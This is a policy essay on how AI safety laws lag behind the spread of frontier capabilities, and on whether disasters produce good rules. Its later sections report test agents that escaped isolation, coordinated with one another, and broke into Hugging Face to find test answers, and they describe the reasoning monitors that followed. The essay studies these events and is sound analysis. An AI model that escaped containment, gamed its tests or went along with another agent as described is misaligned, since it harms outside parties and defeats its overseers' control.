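| New York RAISE Act | 5 March 2025 | 19 December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 22 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 3 February 2026 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; safety plans and audits from 1 January 2028 | 11; 23 for plans and audits |
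| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 21 April 2021 | 13 June 2024 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | 51; 63 for fines |

The European figures overstate the delay somewhat, because the original proposal did not cover general-purpose models and legislators added them later. But none of these laws imposed its first duties within four to seven months of being introduced, which is how long open-weight models have recently taken to match leading closed models at hacking.

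Illinois came closest. The date in the table is for an earlier bill of the same name, listed in BillTrack50's *IL SB3312* (2026). SB 315 began in January 2025 as a technical change to a law on predatory loans, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*. On 11 May 2026, Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed an amendment that replaced the entire text with rules for AI developers, and the legislature passed the bill 18 days later. It could move that fast partly because California and New York had already worked out most of the wording. But Illinois legislators gave companies until January 2028 to publish their safety plans.

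If Illinois had started on the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and kept to the same timetable, the first duties would have begun around March 2027 and the audits around March 2028. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind as Mythos Preview's by the end of September 2026, before either date.

Legislatures could shorten some of this delay. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act after about nine months, but developers then had another year to prepare, partly because of an amendment that, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, gave them more time to comply. California allowed only three months after signature, but SB 53 still took a year from start to finish. A government that starts writing a law when it first sees a dangerous capability will probably finish after the capability has spread.

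### Rules that are already in place

A law can arrive in time if it sets in advance the level at which it applies. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (individual calculations). According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will, which could be before training ends. The duties to assess and reduce risks then apply without another vote by legislators.

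The Commission can also apply the same duties to a smaller model if it is as capable as the most advanced ones, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. That would cover a later developer that needed less compute than the first.

The three state laws also apply automatically to new models, but they require less. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day it releases a frontier model. The developer could discover that a model has a new hacking ability, describe it in the summary and release the model the same day. The law does not give officials the power to delay the release. If the developer breaks its own safety plan, the fine is at most $1 million per violation.

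Large developers use new models internally before they sell them. SB 53 requires these developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use. Officials might therefore learn about a dangerous ability while the model is still private. But they have to keep the summaries confidential, so the warning may not reach the hospitals and water companies that need to prepare.

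The European Commission could not impose fines during the first year of the EU's rules, and developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Europe's stronger powers also depend on having staff to use them. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that the EU's AI Office has 145 staff, with 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The Commission has asked for another 38. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

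A shortage of auditors also takes years to fix. On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813, which sets criteria for approving independent organisations to check AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the register must be ready by January 2029, a year after Illinois starts requiring audits. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed both bills because national and international standards are still developing, and feared California would add to a patchwork of conflicting rules. That is a real drawback of starting early, but if California waited for those standards before it began approving auditors, it would have few people ready to apply them.

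### Who falls outside the laws

California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of their requirements apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, together with that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

Compute limits stop covering a capability about as fast as it spreads. Suppose it takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today to train a model that can carry out a certain kind of attack. If training becomes six times more efficient every year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, another developer could train an equally capable model below the states' limit after about five months and below the EU's limit of 10²⁵ after 20 months.

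Under SB 53's revenue limit, smaller companies don't count as large developers even when they train very large models. A company with $400 million in revenue would have to publish basic facts about its model, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents, but it would not need a safety plan. The penalties for failing to publish or report apply only to large developers. A start-up that gives its weights away might have millions of users and still have revenue below the limit.

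California's legislators knew about this gap. In their findings, included in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), they wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. They added that these companies' models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that the state may then need another law. From 2027, a state department must review the definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes, and it must aim to keep the definitions at the frontier. An earlier version of the bill had more reach. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped an audit requirement and removed the attorney general's power to update the definitions.

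People who modify open-weight models are mostly exempt too. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a frontier developer is someone who has personally used, or intends to use, more compute than the limit. A person who downloads a model and trains it to stop refusing dangerous requests uses only a tiny fraction of that. In the EU, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If that figure is unknown and the model poses systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Commission set the threshold high so that a company could adapt a model for its own customers without facing the full set of rules. That is sensible for such companies, but it also exempts people who remove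 a model's safeguards.

Distillation is a more surprising omission. The New York State Senate's original bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), would have covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million. This was one of the few provisions written with later developers in mind, but the final version, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, omits it.

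On paper, foreign developers are easier to reach. The AI Act covers companies anywhere in the world that make a model available in the EU, including as a free download. Open models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. The RAISE Act covers models that anyone develops, deploys or operates even partly in New York, and its definition of deploying includes letting other people copy a model. A Chinese company that publishes the weights of a large enough model could therefore have duties under both laws. Collecting a fine is harder if the company has no office, staff or paying customers in the EU or New York.

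The state laws' definition of catastrophic risk also poorly covers harm spread across many incidents, because it requires a "single incident" to exceed 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. If a thousand criminals each used the same model to shut down one small clinic, they could do enormous damage without any one attack meeting the definition.

Another part of the definition should last longer. A developer does not have to count help that people could get from public sources, but other general-purpose AI models do not qualify as public sources. So a company cannot excuse a dangerous model by arguing that an open-weight model already gives the same instructions.

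### Followers who copy the rules

Standards can spread by imitation, as they did among the three states. Lawmakers estimate that these states together make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine concludes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the states have in effect set a national standard, because developers offer the same models everywhere. OpenAI's Lehane hopes Congress will eventually write the states' common rules into federal law, an approach he calls "reverse federalism".

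Congress could also replace state laws with something weaker. The Trump administration strongly opposes state laws on AI developers, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. When states copy one another's laws, the rules apply in more places but not to more developers, because the states also copy the limits on which developers are covered.

Imitation matters more if it reaches the companies that are catching up, which are mostly Chinese. One of them, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024 alongside OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The signatories agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed separate domestic commitments on matters such as safety testing and transparency.

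Chinese researchers have also endorsed ideas close to the case for early standards. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. It recommends that where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, developers should test for dangerous capabilities before deployment and set thresholds in advance. It defines frontier AI by what a system can do, with no fixed limit on compute, which avoids the problem the American states have with efficient newcomers.

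The contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax, but the report binds none of these companies. Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek are not listed among the contributors. The report recommends keeping the ability to roll back or shut down a model, which a developer loses after publishing the weights. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements in an area that includes the governance of open-source AI.

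Such promises have some value, because a company that has announced a threshold is easier to criticise for ignoring it. But they are weak evidence of what a company will do when a rival is about to publish. Z.ai had signed the Seoul commitments and still planned to release GLM-5.3's weights only two weeks after announcing the model.

### Access to a market

Governments can put more pressure on companies that want to sell something. A developer that charges European businesses for its model has contracts to lose, and one that hosts its model can add the safeguards regulators ask for. Many companies have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which gives them a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Soares names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. A company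 that refuses the code must still obey the law and show its compliance in another way.

This pressure is weakest on developers that release open weights, whose models spread fastest. A developer that publishes free weights to build its reputation loses little when a government closes its market, and people there can download the model from somewhere else. Some open developers also sell hosted versions of their models, which gives regulators some influence over them. A regulator could use that influence to demand testing before the next release, but this would not affect models already released.

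### Hosts and training data

Companies that host other people's models could take on some of the duties. Most people who want to use a model as large as Moonshot's Kimi K3 must rent machines. A law could require hosting companies to check who their customers are, watch for signs of an attack and cut off people who break the rules. It would work equally well for American and Chinese models, including those whose developers no longer exist. The state laws place their duties on developers instead.

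Such a rule would be useful only for a limited time. Frontier abilities have been taking several months to reach open-weight models in general and about a year to reach consumer hardware. Monitoring by hosts could therefore add perhaps half a year to the period in which someone can intervene, unless attackers rent machines in a country without the rule. Monitoring would also reduce the privacy that attracts many honest users to open models, because hosts would have to look at what their customers are doing to detect attacks.

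Developers can instead remove dangerous material from the training data. Training a finished model to refuse leaves the knowledge in place, so a user who removes the refusals can get all of it. If the model never learned how to make a particular virus more contagious, the user has to find that information elsewhere and either retrain the model on it or supply the documents with each request. Every copy of the model has this protection, which is unusual for a safeguard.

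Filtering dangerous material out of training data suits biology better than hacking. A model can probably help most students and doctors without knowing the details of a few dangerous experiments. But finding a security flaw draws on the same skills as writing good software, so developers can remove less without making the product worse. Moonshot removed cyberattack material before training Kimi K3.1 Pro, which at least shows that a leading open developer is willing to try. None of the four laws requires this, and filtering one company's model has no effect on a rival's.

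### Controlling a physical step

Gene-synthesis screening does not depend on who has the model. Suppliers that screen orders compare the requested DNA sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Benchtop machines that print DNA need similar checks, because their owners can make DNA without ordering it.

The federal government issued its Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening in 2024. It relied mainly on the government's funding power, telling researchers with federal grants to buy only from suppliers that screen. California's AB 1864 extends the idea to private customers. It became law on 30 September 2026, less than eight months after its introduction, according to CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026). Under the May version, a manufacturer could not produce benchtop synthesis machines in California, or sell them to customers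 there, without following the federal framework, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

By relying on a federal standard, California avoided writing its own but made its law depend on federal decisions. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the federal screening framework within 90 days. More than a year later, California's legislative analysts were still describing AB 1864 in terms of the September 2024 version. The summary of the enacted law in GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026) refers more broadly to federal law, regulations or guidance that provide screening standards. This wording lets California's rules change with the federal standard without a new vote, whether that standard gets better or worse.

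Screening DNA orders might outlast a rule on developers. Suppose five companies can build a model able to guide someone through making a virus, and a safety law covers all five. If 25 developers can do it two years later and the law still covers only the original five, it covers a fifth of them. A screening law that covers suppliers with 80 per cent of the DNA market would still cover 80 per cent, however many models there are.

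But an attacker would look for the other 20 per cent. Someone turned away by a Californian supplier could try one in another country, split a sequence into harmless-looking pieces and order them from several companies, or buy an old machine. AI may also help people design dangerous sequences unlike any on the list. The deterrent for suppliers was also small, at least in the May version, which set a civil penalty of up to $1,000, according to the California Senate Committee on Health. Screening therefore needs national and then international coverage to achieve most of its benefit. It is still easier to bring a limited number of DNA suppliers under one rule than everyone who has downloaded a model.

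Hacking has no comparable bottleneck, since an attacker needs only a computer and a connection. The argument for controlling a physical step therefore applies to biological and chemical weapons but not to cyberattacks. Defending against those falls to hosts, software makers and the people who install their updates.

### What the United States and China could agree on

A supplier or developer in the United States or China can undo the other country's precautions, which gives the two governments a reason to cooperate. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run an unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese experts on AI and national security. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan draws on this dialogue to suggest how the two countries could deal with terrorists and criminals who use AI. They could adopt common guidelines on what models should refuse to do,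 so that attackers do not pick whichever country's models are less strict, a practice Chan calls "safety arbitrage". They could also share what they learn about people who try to misuse models, and set up a hotline in case a group attacks one country and makes the other look responsible.

Shared refusals would help only with models that a company hosts. The hotline and the exchange of information would still be useful after capabilities had spread, perhaps more so, because there would be more attackers who could be mistaken for a government.

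Two replies to Chan show how far the sides are from a treaty. Qi Haotian, from the Chinese delegation, supports cooperation in small steps, such as parallel safeguards for chemical and biological questions. Qi opposes "broad limitations on capability diffusion", which could hold back poorer countries. This position would allow screening of DNA orders but probably not an agreement to stop publishing powerful models. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings doubts that either side could easily check on the other, because computers and biology laboratories are much harder to spot than nuclear plants. Countries have never managed to agree on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, which has the same difficulty.

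### Whether incumbents are writing rules for themselves

The leading companies now support many of these laws, and some people distrust the laws for that reason. They suspect that large companies welcome rules they can afford to burden rivals who cannot afford them. According to Axios, President Trump's adviser David Sacks called Dario Amodei's November 2026 plan for federal legislation "regulatory capture".

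Fixed costs make this plausible. Suppose audits, safety plans and the staff to produce them cost $20 million a year. A company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.04 per cent of it on compliance, while one with $500 million would spend 4 per cent. If a government also had to approve each model before release, as Amodei proposes for the most capable ones, an established company with a large legal department would have a further advantage.

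The state laws that OpenAI supported are a poor example of incumbents backing rules to keep start-ups out, because almost all the laws' costs fall on the incumbents. A developer with revenue of $500 million or less needs no safety plan and no audit. New York and Illinois also charge large frontier developers for the cost of running the system. Lehane also argues that public standards would reduce the power of the leading laboratories, which otherwise set their own rules for managing frontier risks.

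However, companies can influence a rule without using it against competitors. SB 53 lets each large developer write its own safety plan and penalises it for breaking that plan, which gives it a reason to promise little. The plan must describe how the company takes account of "industry-consensus best practices", and the industry's biggest members do most to form that consensus. In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids either side to hold a financial interest in the other and bans payment that depends on the result, but an auditor who wants to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient.

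The revenue limit that spares start-ups the burden Sacks complains about also exempts many of the developers who will reach today's dangerous capabilities later. A legislature could lower the limit to $50 million to include more of them, but the same $20 million in compliance costs would then take 40 per cent of the smallest covered company's revenue, and Sacks's complaint would be justified. The legislature could reduce that cost by asking small developers only to test for a short list of dangerous abilities before publishing weights.

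## Whether disasters and near misses produce good rules

People who would wait for serious harm before regulating frontier AI expect governments to learn what to do from that harm. This works only if the harm comes while rules can still prevent something worse, people understand what caused it, and legislators choose rules that fit the cause. Disasters in other industries have often failed to meet at least one of these conditions. AI had a near miss in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test.

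### Kinds of warning

*Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list compiled by the research group AI Impacts, distinguishes several terms that people often use interchangeably. In the strict sense, a warning shot is a global catastrophe that makes an even worse one less likely by making people more worried. No AI incident has come close to that, and people who debate AI usually use the term for something much milder.

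People in a theatre who smell smoke may stay seated because nobody else is moving. When a fire alarm rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. A "trigger event", a term from the theory of protest, is a shocking, widely reported incident that vividly shows the public a social problem.

A legislator who privately worries about AI but doesn't want to seem hysterical may need only a public sign that others are worried too, which can come without anyone being hurt. Claude Mythos Preview may have partly provided such a sign in the spring of 2026, when officials could see other officials taking it seriously. A trigger event brings much more attention, but the public may still misunderstand what went wrong.

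### What earlier disasters led to

AI Impacts lists a dozen events, or kinds of event, that activists used to argue for rules on a technology. The table shows seven of them.

| Event | Harm | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Tuskegee syphilis study, revealed 1972 | Researchers left hundreds of Black men untreated for decades | National Research Act, 1974 |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Too small to measure | Tighter nuclear regulation, a trend already under way |
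| Ozone hole, 1985 | More ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | About 30 deaths within three months; disputed estimates of thousands later | Italy closed its nuclear plants; two treaties on nuclear accidents |
| *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, 1989 | 10 million gallons of oil in an Alaskan sound | Oil Pollution Act, 1990 |
| Mad cow disease in people, 1995 | Deaths, mainly in one region | Opposition to genetically modified crops |
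| COVID-19, 2019 | Millions of deaths | Few changes to rules on virus research |

In these cases the size of the harm is a poor guide to the size of the response. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a power station in Pennsylvania, is usually cited as a small accident with a huge effect, because no new American nuclear plant began construction for decades afterwards. But AI Impacts credits the accident only with reinforcing a trend, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission dates from 1975 and companies had cancelled many planned plants before the accident. The response may not have been a good one, if Winter and Bullock are right that overregulating nuclear power led to deaths.

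The ozone hole is a better model. Scientists had already predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer. When measurements showed widespread damage over Antarctica and linked it to CFCs, governments knew which chemicals to phase out, and they agreed on the Montreal Protocol within two years.

Mad cow disease spread because farmers fed cattle meat-and-bone meal, which has nothing to do with genetic engineering. Yet opposition to genetically modified organisms rose by double digits in many European countries between 1996 and 1999, campaigners persuaded supermarkets to stop selling them, and national bans amounted to a moratorium. AI Impacts also links this outcome to the cloning of Dolly the sheep, announced in 1997, so it is unclear how much either event contributed. An AI disaster might likewise turn people against whichever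 use of AI they already disliked.

COVID-19 did far more harm than anything else in the table, and scientists still disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025), who want a worldwide halt to the development of superhuman AI, argue that even a remote chance of a laboratory origin should have been enough to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. They make this argument in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As of August 2025, such research continued largely unhindered around the world, although the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it.

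A success rate calculated from these cases would be misleading, because they include only events that activists managed to use and leave out near misses that everyone ignored. AI Impacts also warns that it did not read some of its sources thoroughly or check whether they were representative.

Still, in the apparent successes (the responses to the oil spill, the ozone hole and the Tuskegee study), people broadly agreed on the cause, and regulators could apply the remedy to the next tanker, chemical factory or medical experiment. They could not apply a later law in the same way to a model whose weights are already public.

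Even these responses took one to two years, and the response to the research scandals took longer if counted from the first scandal. In 1964 the public learned that doctors in New York had injected elderly patients with live cancer cells without their consent. Congress held hearings, and more hospitals set up review committees, but the National Institutes of Health avoided responsibility. Congress passed the act that led to review boards at all federally funded institutions only after two more scandals, Willowbrook in 1971 and Tuskegee in 1972. By comparison, open-weight models now catch up with the leading closed ones within months.

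### What an incident needs to change policy

Campaigners who want governments to halt frontier AI development have proposed eight conditions for a useful warning shot. The incident has to happen, and while prevention is still possible. It should make a strong impression, unfold suddenly and surprise people, because slow or expected harms change few minds. People must blame AI for it, rightly or wrongly, and want less AI development as a result. Someone must also have a well-developed policy ready. The table applies these conditions to an AI-assisted pandemic and an AI-assisted attack on infrastructure.

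| Condition | Pandemic | Attack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| It happens | Uncertain | Very likely |
| In time | Doubtful, since governments would be busy with the outbreak | Probably, if the first attacks are limited |
| Strong impression | Yes | Yes, if daily life stops |
| Sudden | Yes | Doubtful, since attacks may worsen gradually |
| Surprising | Yes | Only if unusually severe |
| Blamed on AI | Doubtful | Likely |
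| Turns people against AI development | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Policy ready | Partly, such as DNA screening | Partly, such as safeguards and audits |

A pandemic would draw attention, but people might never learn that AI had contributed to it. Even if investigators traced the virus to one person's laboratory, its genes might not show that a chatbot had helped. The evidence would be in the person's conversations with the model, which the company hosting it might have deleted. If the attacker had run a downloaded copy, no company would have a record of them.

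A cyberattack is easier to connect with AI, partly because software agents work at speeds no person could match, but it is hard to get people to care about one. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, which made little lasting impression outside the security profession. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, but not the controls of the pipeline itself. The company still stopped pumping, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House became involved. Visible disruption seems to matter more than how clever or physically destructive an attack is.

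After either disaster, many people would ask for more AI. Researchers would want it to design vaccines, and security teams would want it to find the next flaw before an attacker did. The campaigners count that outcome as a failed warning because they want development to stop. An advocate of societal adaptation would count it as a success if it led to better defences. The seventh condition therefore tests for one particular response, and good rules could follow without that response.

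The list also makes a useful warning look less likely than it is, because an event need not meet all eight conditions. If each had an 80 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others, all eight would hold only about 17 per cent of the time. The ozone layer met only some of them. It thinned over years and scientists had predicted it, yet governments agreed a treaty because the cause was clear and they could act on it.

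### Why people read the same event differently

The writer known as Gwern goes further in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, calling a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition nothing terrible has happened yet, so one person sees a narrow escape and another sees a minor bug that engineers fixed. On this view, people who say they will take a risk seriously after a warning shot are saying only that they will believe in it once something convinces them.

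Gwern uses Sydney, the Bing chatbot personality that threatened users in 2023, as an example of how harmless failures can make people less worried. Sydney couldn't carry out its threats, so people found them funny and made songs and jokes about them, and each further episode seemed less worrying than the last. Investigators of plane crashes and industrial explosions likewise often find that staff saw early faults, nothing bad followed, and everyone came to treat the faults as normal.

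Two reasonable people can respond differently to the same news. Suppose that AI agents escape from a test, and two legislators agree that this is five times as likely if companies are losing control of their models as if they are not. The first legislator had put the chance that companies were losing control at 50 per cent, and should now put it at about 83 per cent. The second had put it at 2 per cent and should now put it at about 9 per cent. Three separate incidents in total should bring the second legislator to about 72 per cent. Gwern is therefore too pessimistic in suggesting that only people who are already persuaded will learn anything. But the sceptic has to keep treating each incident as new evidence, and people who get used to such incidents stop doing so.

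Some campaigners for a pause in AI development conclude that the public has to know in advance what an incident would mean. Suppose an AI system that manages intensive-care equipment kills patients in many hospitals. One hospital blames a power cut, another a faulty update, and a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have settled on an explanation or stopped following the story. If people already know that such a system might act this way, someone may look for the pattern sooner.

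The history of the ozone hole supports this, since scientists had the explanation before they had most of the evidence. But preparing the public means describing harms that have not happened, which can damage campaigners' credibility, as OpenAI found with GPT-2. Preparation can also serve people with a different aim. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks, because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse.

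They also doubt that any warning would involve the danger they fear most. They think an AI system able to defeat humanity would not make a clumsy first attempt, so a survivable disaster would come from a much weaker system. If a terrorist tricked a model into helping with a weapon, companies could say that the model had been too stupid to notice and that a smarter model would solve the problem.

### Whether governments need a disaster at all

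People may not need a disaster to act. Public concern about AI has grown for years without one, and many of those who remain indifferent may not have been paying attention. Politicians could usually survive the disasters that led to past regulation. If they came to believe AI might kill everyone, including themselves, they might treat it more like the threat of war. Governments understood what nuclear weapons could do before anyone had detonated one.

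The record on AI partly supports this argument. Three states passed laws without waiting for a catastrophe, and Mythos Preview changed minds in Washington. The nuclear example is less encouraging, because governments that understood the bomb hurried to build it. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament but could not agree on the details. The argument from politicians' own survival applies mainly to loss of control, because a legislator can expect to live through most terrorist attacks.

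### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. It had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability and tried to isolate them from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents working on separate problems found ways to exchange messages and get online, then broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face to look for the test answers.

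The agents obtained a limited amount of private data and copied some of it to a public page. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and it was already on sale. No person had told the models to attack Hugging Face.

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 problems, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the problems the agents discussed in their messages. Many agents had found an answer that OpenAI's scoring system would have accepted, but continued because they wrongly inferred that it would not be enough. A few wrote that the break-in was unethical and took no part. One hesitated over whether it had permission, then went ahead when another agent told it to.

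OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. The first unauthorised message dates from 12 May, and an OpenAI team noticed some of the behaviour in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage. Staff repaired the damaged system without understanding what the agents had been doing, and restarted the tests. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 10 and 12 July, but OpenAI's security alerts did not prompt an investigation until 19 July. By then Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and announced it.

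This is the kind of habituation Gwern describes, and it happened inside a company with good reason to be alert. People outside OpenAI could not have acted on the signs in May because they did not know about them.

Tracing the incident to its source went much better than it would in a pandemic. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's announcement, and had the records to show what had happened. If the attacker had been a stranger with a downloaded model, investigators might never have learned which model it was.

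### What the companies changed

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It locked away the research model, paused one stage of training for its newest models, and moved staff to security and safety. At the end of August, its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. The company now requires automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning during many tests and training runs. Staff are expected to stop the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

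The new monitoring closely matches what went wrong. OpenAI already had a monitoring system but had not applied it to these tests, and it calculated that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The cause of the other changes is less certain, because OpenAI says it strengthened its safeguards partly in response to the incident and partly because of what its forthcoming Astra model could do.

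Yudkowsky and Soares had complained that AI companies cannot learn from accidents as NASA did after the Apollo 1 fire in 1967, when engineers traced the probable cause to particular wires and a leaking coolant line. They wrote that a laboratory whose model misbehaves simply retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare. OpenAI went further, reviewing training records and bringing in outside investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research. It found that cheating had increased during the research model's training, but it could say only that rewarding this behaviour may have contributed, a far less exact explanation than NASA's.

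OpenAI's existing safety policy had also promised a pause if a model became dangerous enough. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that some experts thought the models might already have reached that level. OpenAI, which both set this capability threshold and decides whether its models have crossed it, said it would consider the question after its investigation.

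The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* recounts that Anthropic checked its own past tests after OpenAI disclosed the incident, and found that several Claude models had escaped supposedly sealed environments and hacked three organisations, beginning as early as April. Without the disclosure, Anthropic might not have looked, and the public might have learned nothing.

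### Several lessons from one break-in

Groups drew different conclusions from the break-in. The Center for AI Safety took it as a reason to slow AI development, because it expects robust computer security to take years to achieve. Public Citizen, in *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), called the break-in a "historic inflection point" and asked for an investigation and stronger federal oversight.

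Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thought the incident supported openness. In a statement published with OpenAI's first account of it (OpenAI, 2026), he said that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety, and that every defender should have broad access to AI. Hugging Face had used open models to investigate the attack. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, says the company had to rely on a Chinese model because American frontier models refused too many of its requests. It cites this in warning that unpredictable government restrictions and overcautious safeguards could push customers towards Chinese AI.

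Each of these readings has some basis in what happened. OpenAI failed to contain its own models, and safeguards meant to stop attackers also hindered the victim. Someone who already favoured regulation, openness or competition with China could find support for that position in the incident. This is good evidence for Gwern's view of what people learn from near misses, though the incident did persuade OpenAI and Anthropic to look for problems they had overlooked.

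The break-in probably did more to add to existing public worry about AI than to create it. A survey published in June, before the break-in, had found that 63 per cent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. On 18 July, three days before OpenAI admitted its role, people in 42 states protested against data centres, mainly over electricity, water and noise. The *Pacing the Frontier* letter from AI company employees appeared a week after the admission, but its main subject was the automation of AI research, which the signatories had reasons to worry about regardless of the break-in.

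### What changed in Washington

Two bills appeared within days. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes an AI Kill Switch Act from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, that would let federal officials order a company to shut down a dangerous model. Six House members, possibly including Lieu or Moran, proposed security audits by independent auditors whom the Commerce Department would accredit.

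The incident clearly helped bring these bills forward, but the ideas were older. California's vetoed SB 1047 had included a kill switch. Senator Mark Warner had already proposed before OpenAI's disclosure that the National Security Agency test powerful models prior to release, and he afterwards cited the incident as proof that he was right.

A kill switch is also a poor match for this failure. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time, but did not know what they were doing until a week after they broke in. Testing before public release would not have helped either, because OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible, and the harm happened during a test. Rules on how companies isolate and monitor tests, with a duty to report escapes, would fit the cause much better.

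*OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action, bipartisan House bill* describes a House bill that would require reporting and set penalties of up to $20 million a day, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. But the bill would apply only to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI, so it would leave the same gap for smaller developers as the state laws.

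The incident had a more direct effect on congressional oversight. *Oversight Letter to OpenAI*, from Representative Casar's office, demanded hearings and complained that the company had not released the relevant logs. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation after reading OpenAI's report, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hawley called the company's conduct "reckless" and objected that it had blacked out important details. His letter also mentioned three Anthropic researchers who had just said publicly that AI had a more than 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within a decade.

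Another warning from Anthropic's staff, which involved no damage to anyone's systems, may have done more for legislation than the break-in did. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) cites reports that senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a safety bill largely because an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned. Coxon had warned that the race to build self-improving models might lead to human extinction.

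Neither produced a law before the November elections. In mid-September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to pass one had essentially gone. Senator John Kennedy wanted to pass a narrower bill requiring a kill switch that companies would control, because he thought a broader one "would be impossible" in the time left.

The White House had begun to act before the incident. On 2 June President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, asking companies to let the government review the cybersecurity of their most capable models up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* called it a shift towards federal oversight. The order gave officials 60 days for work on the secure release of frontier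 models. That deadline fell at the start of August, so the order, not the break-in, probably led to the outline of a voluntary review that companies received that month.

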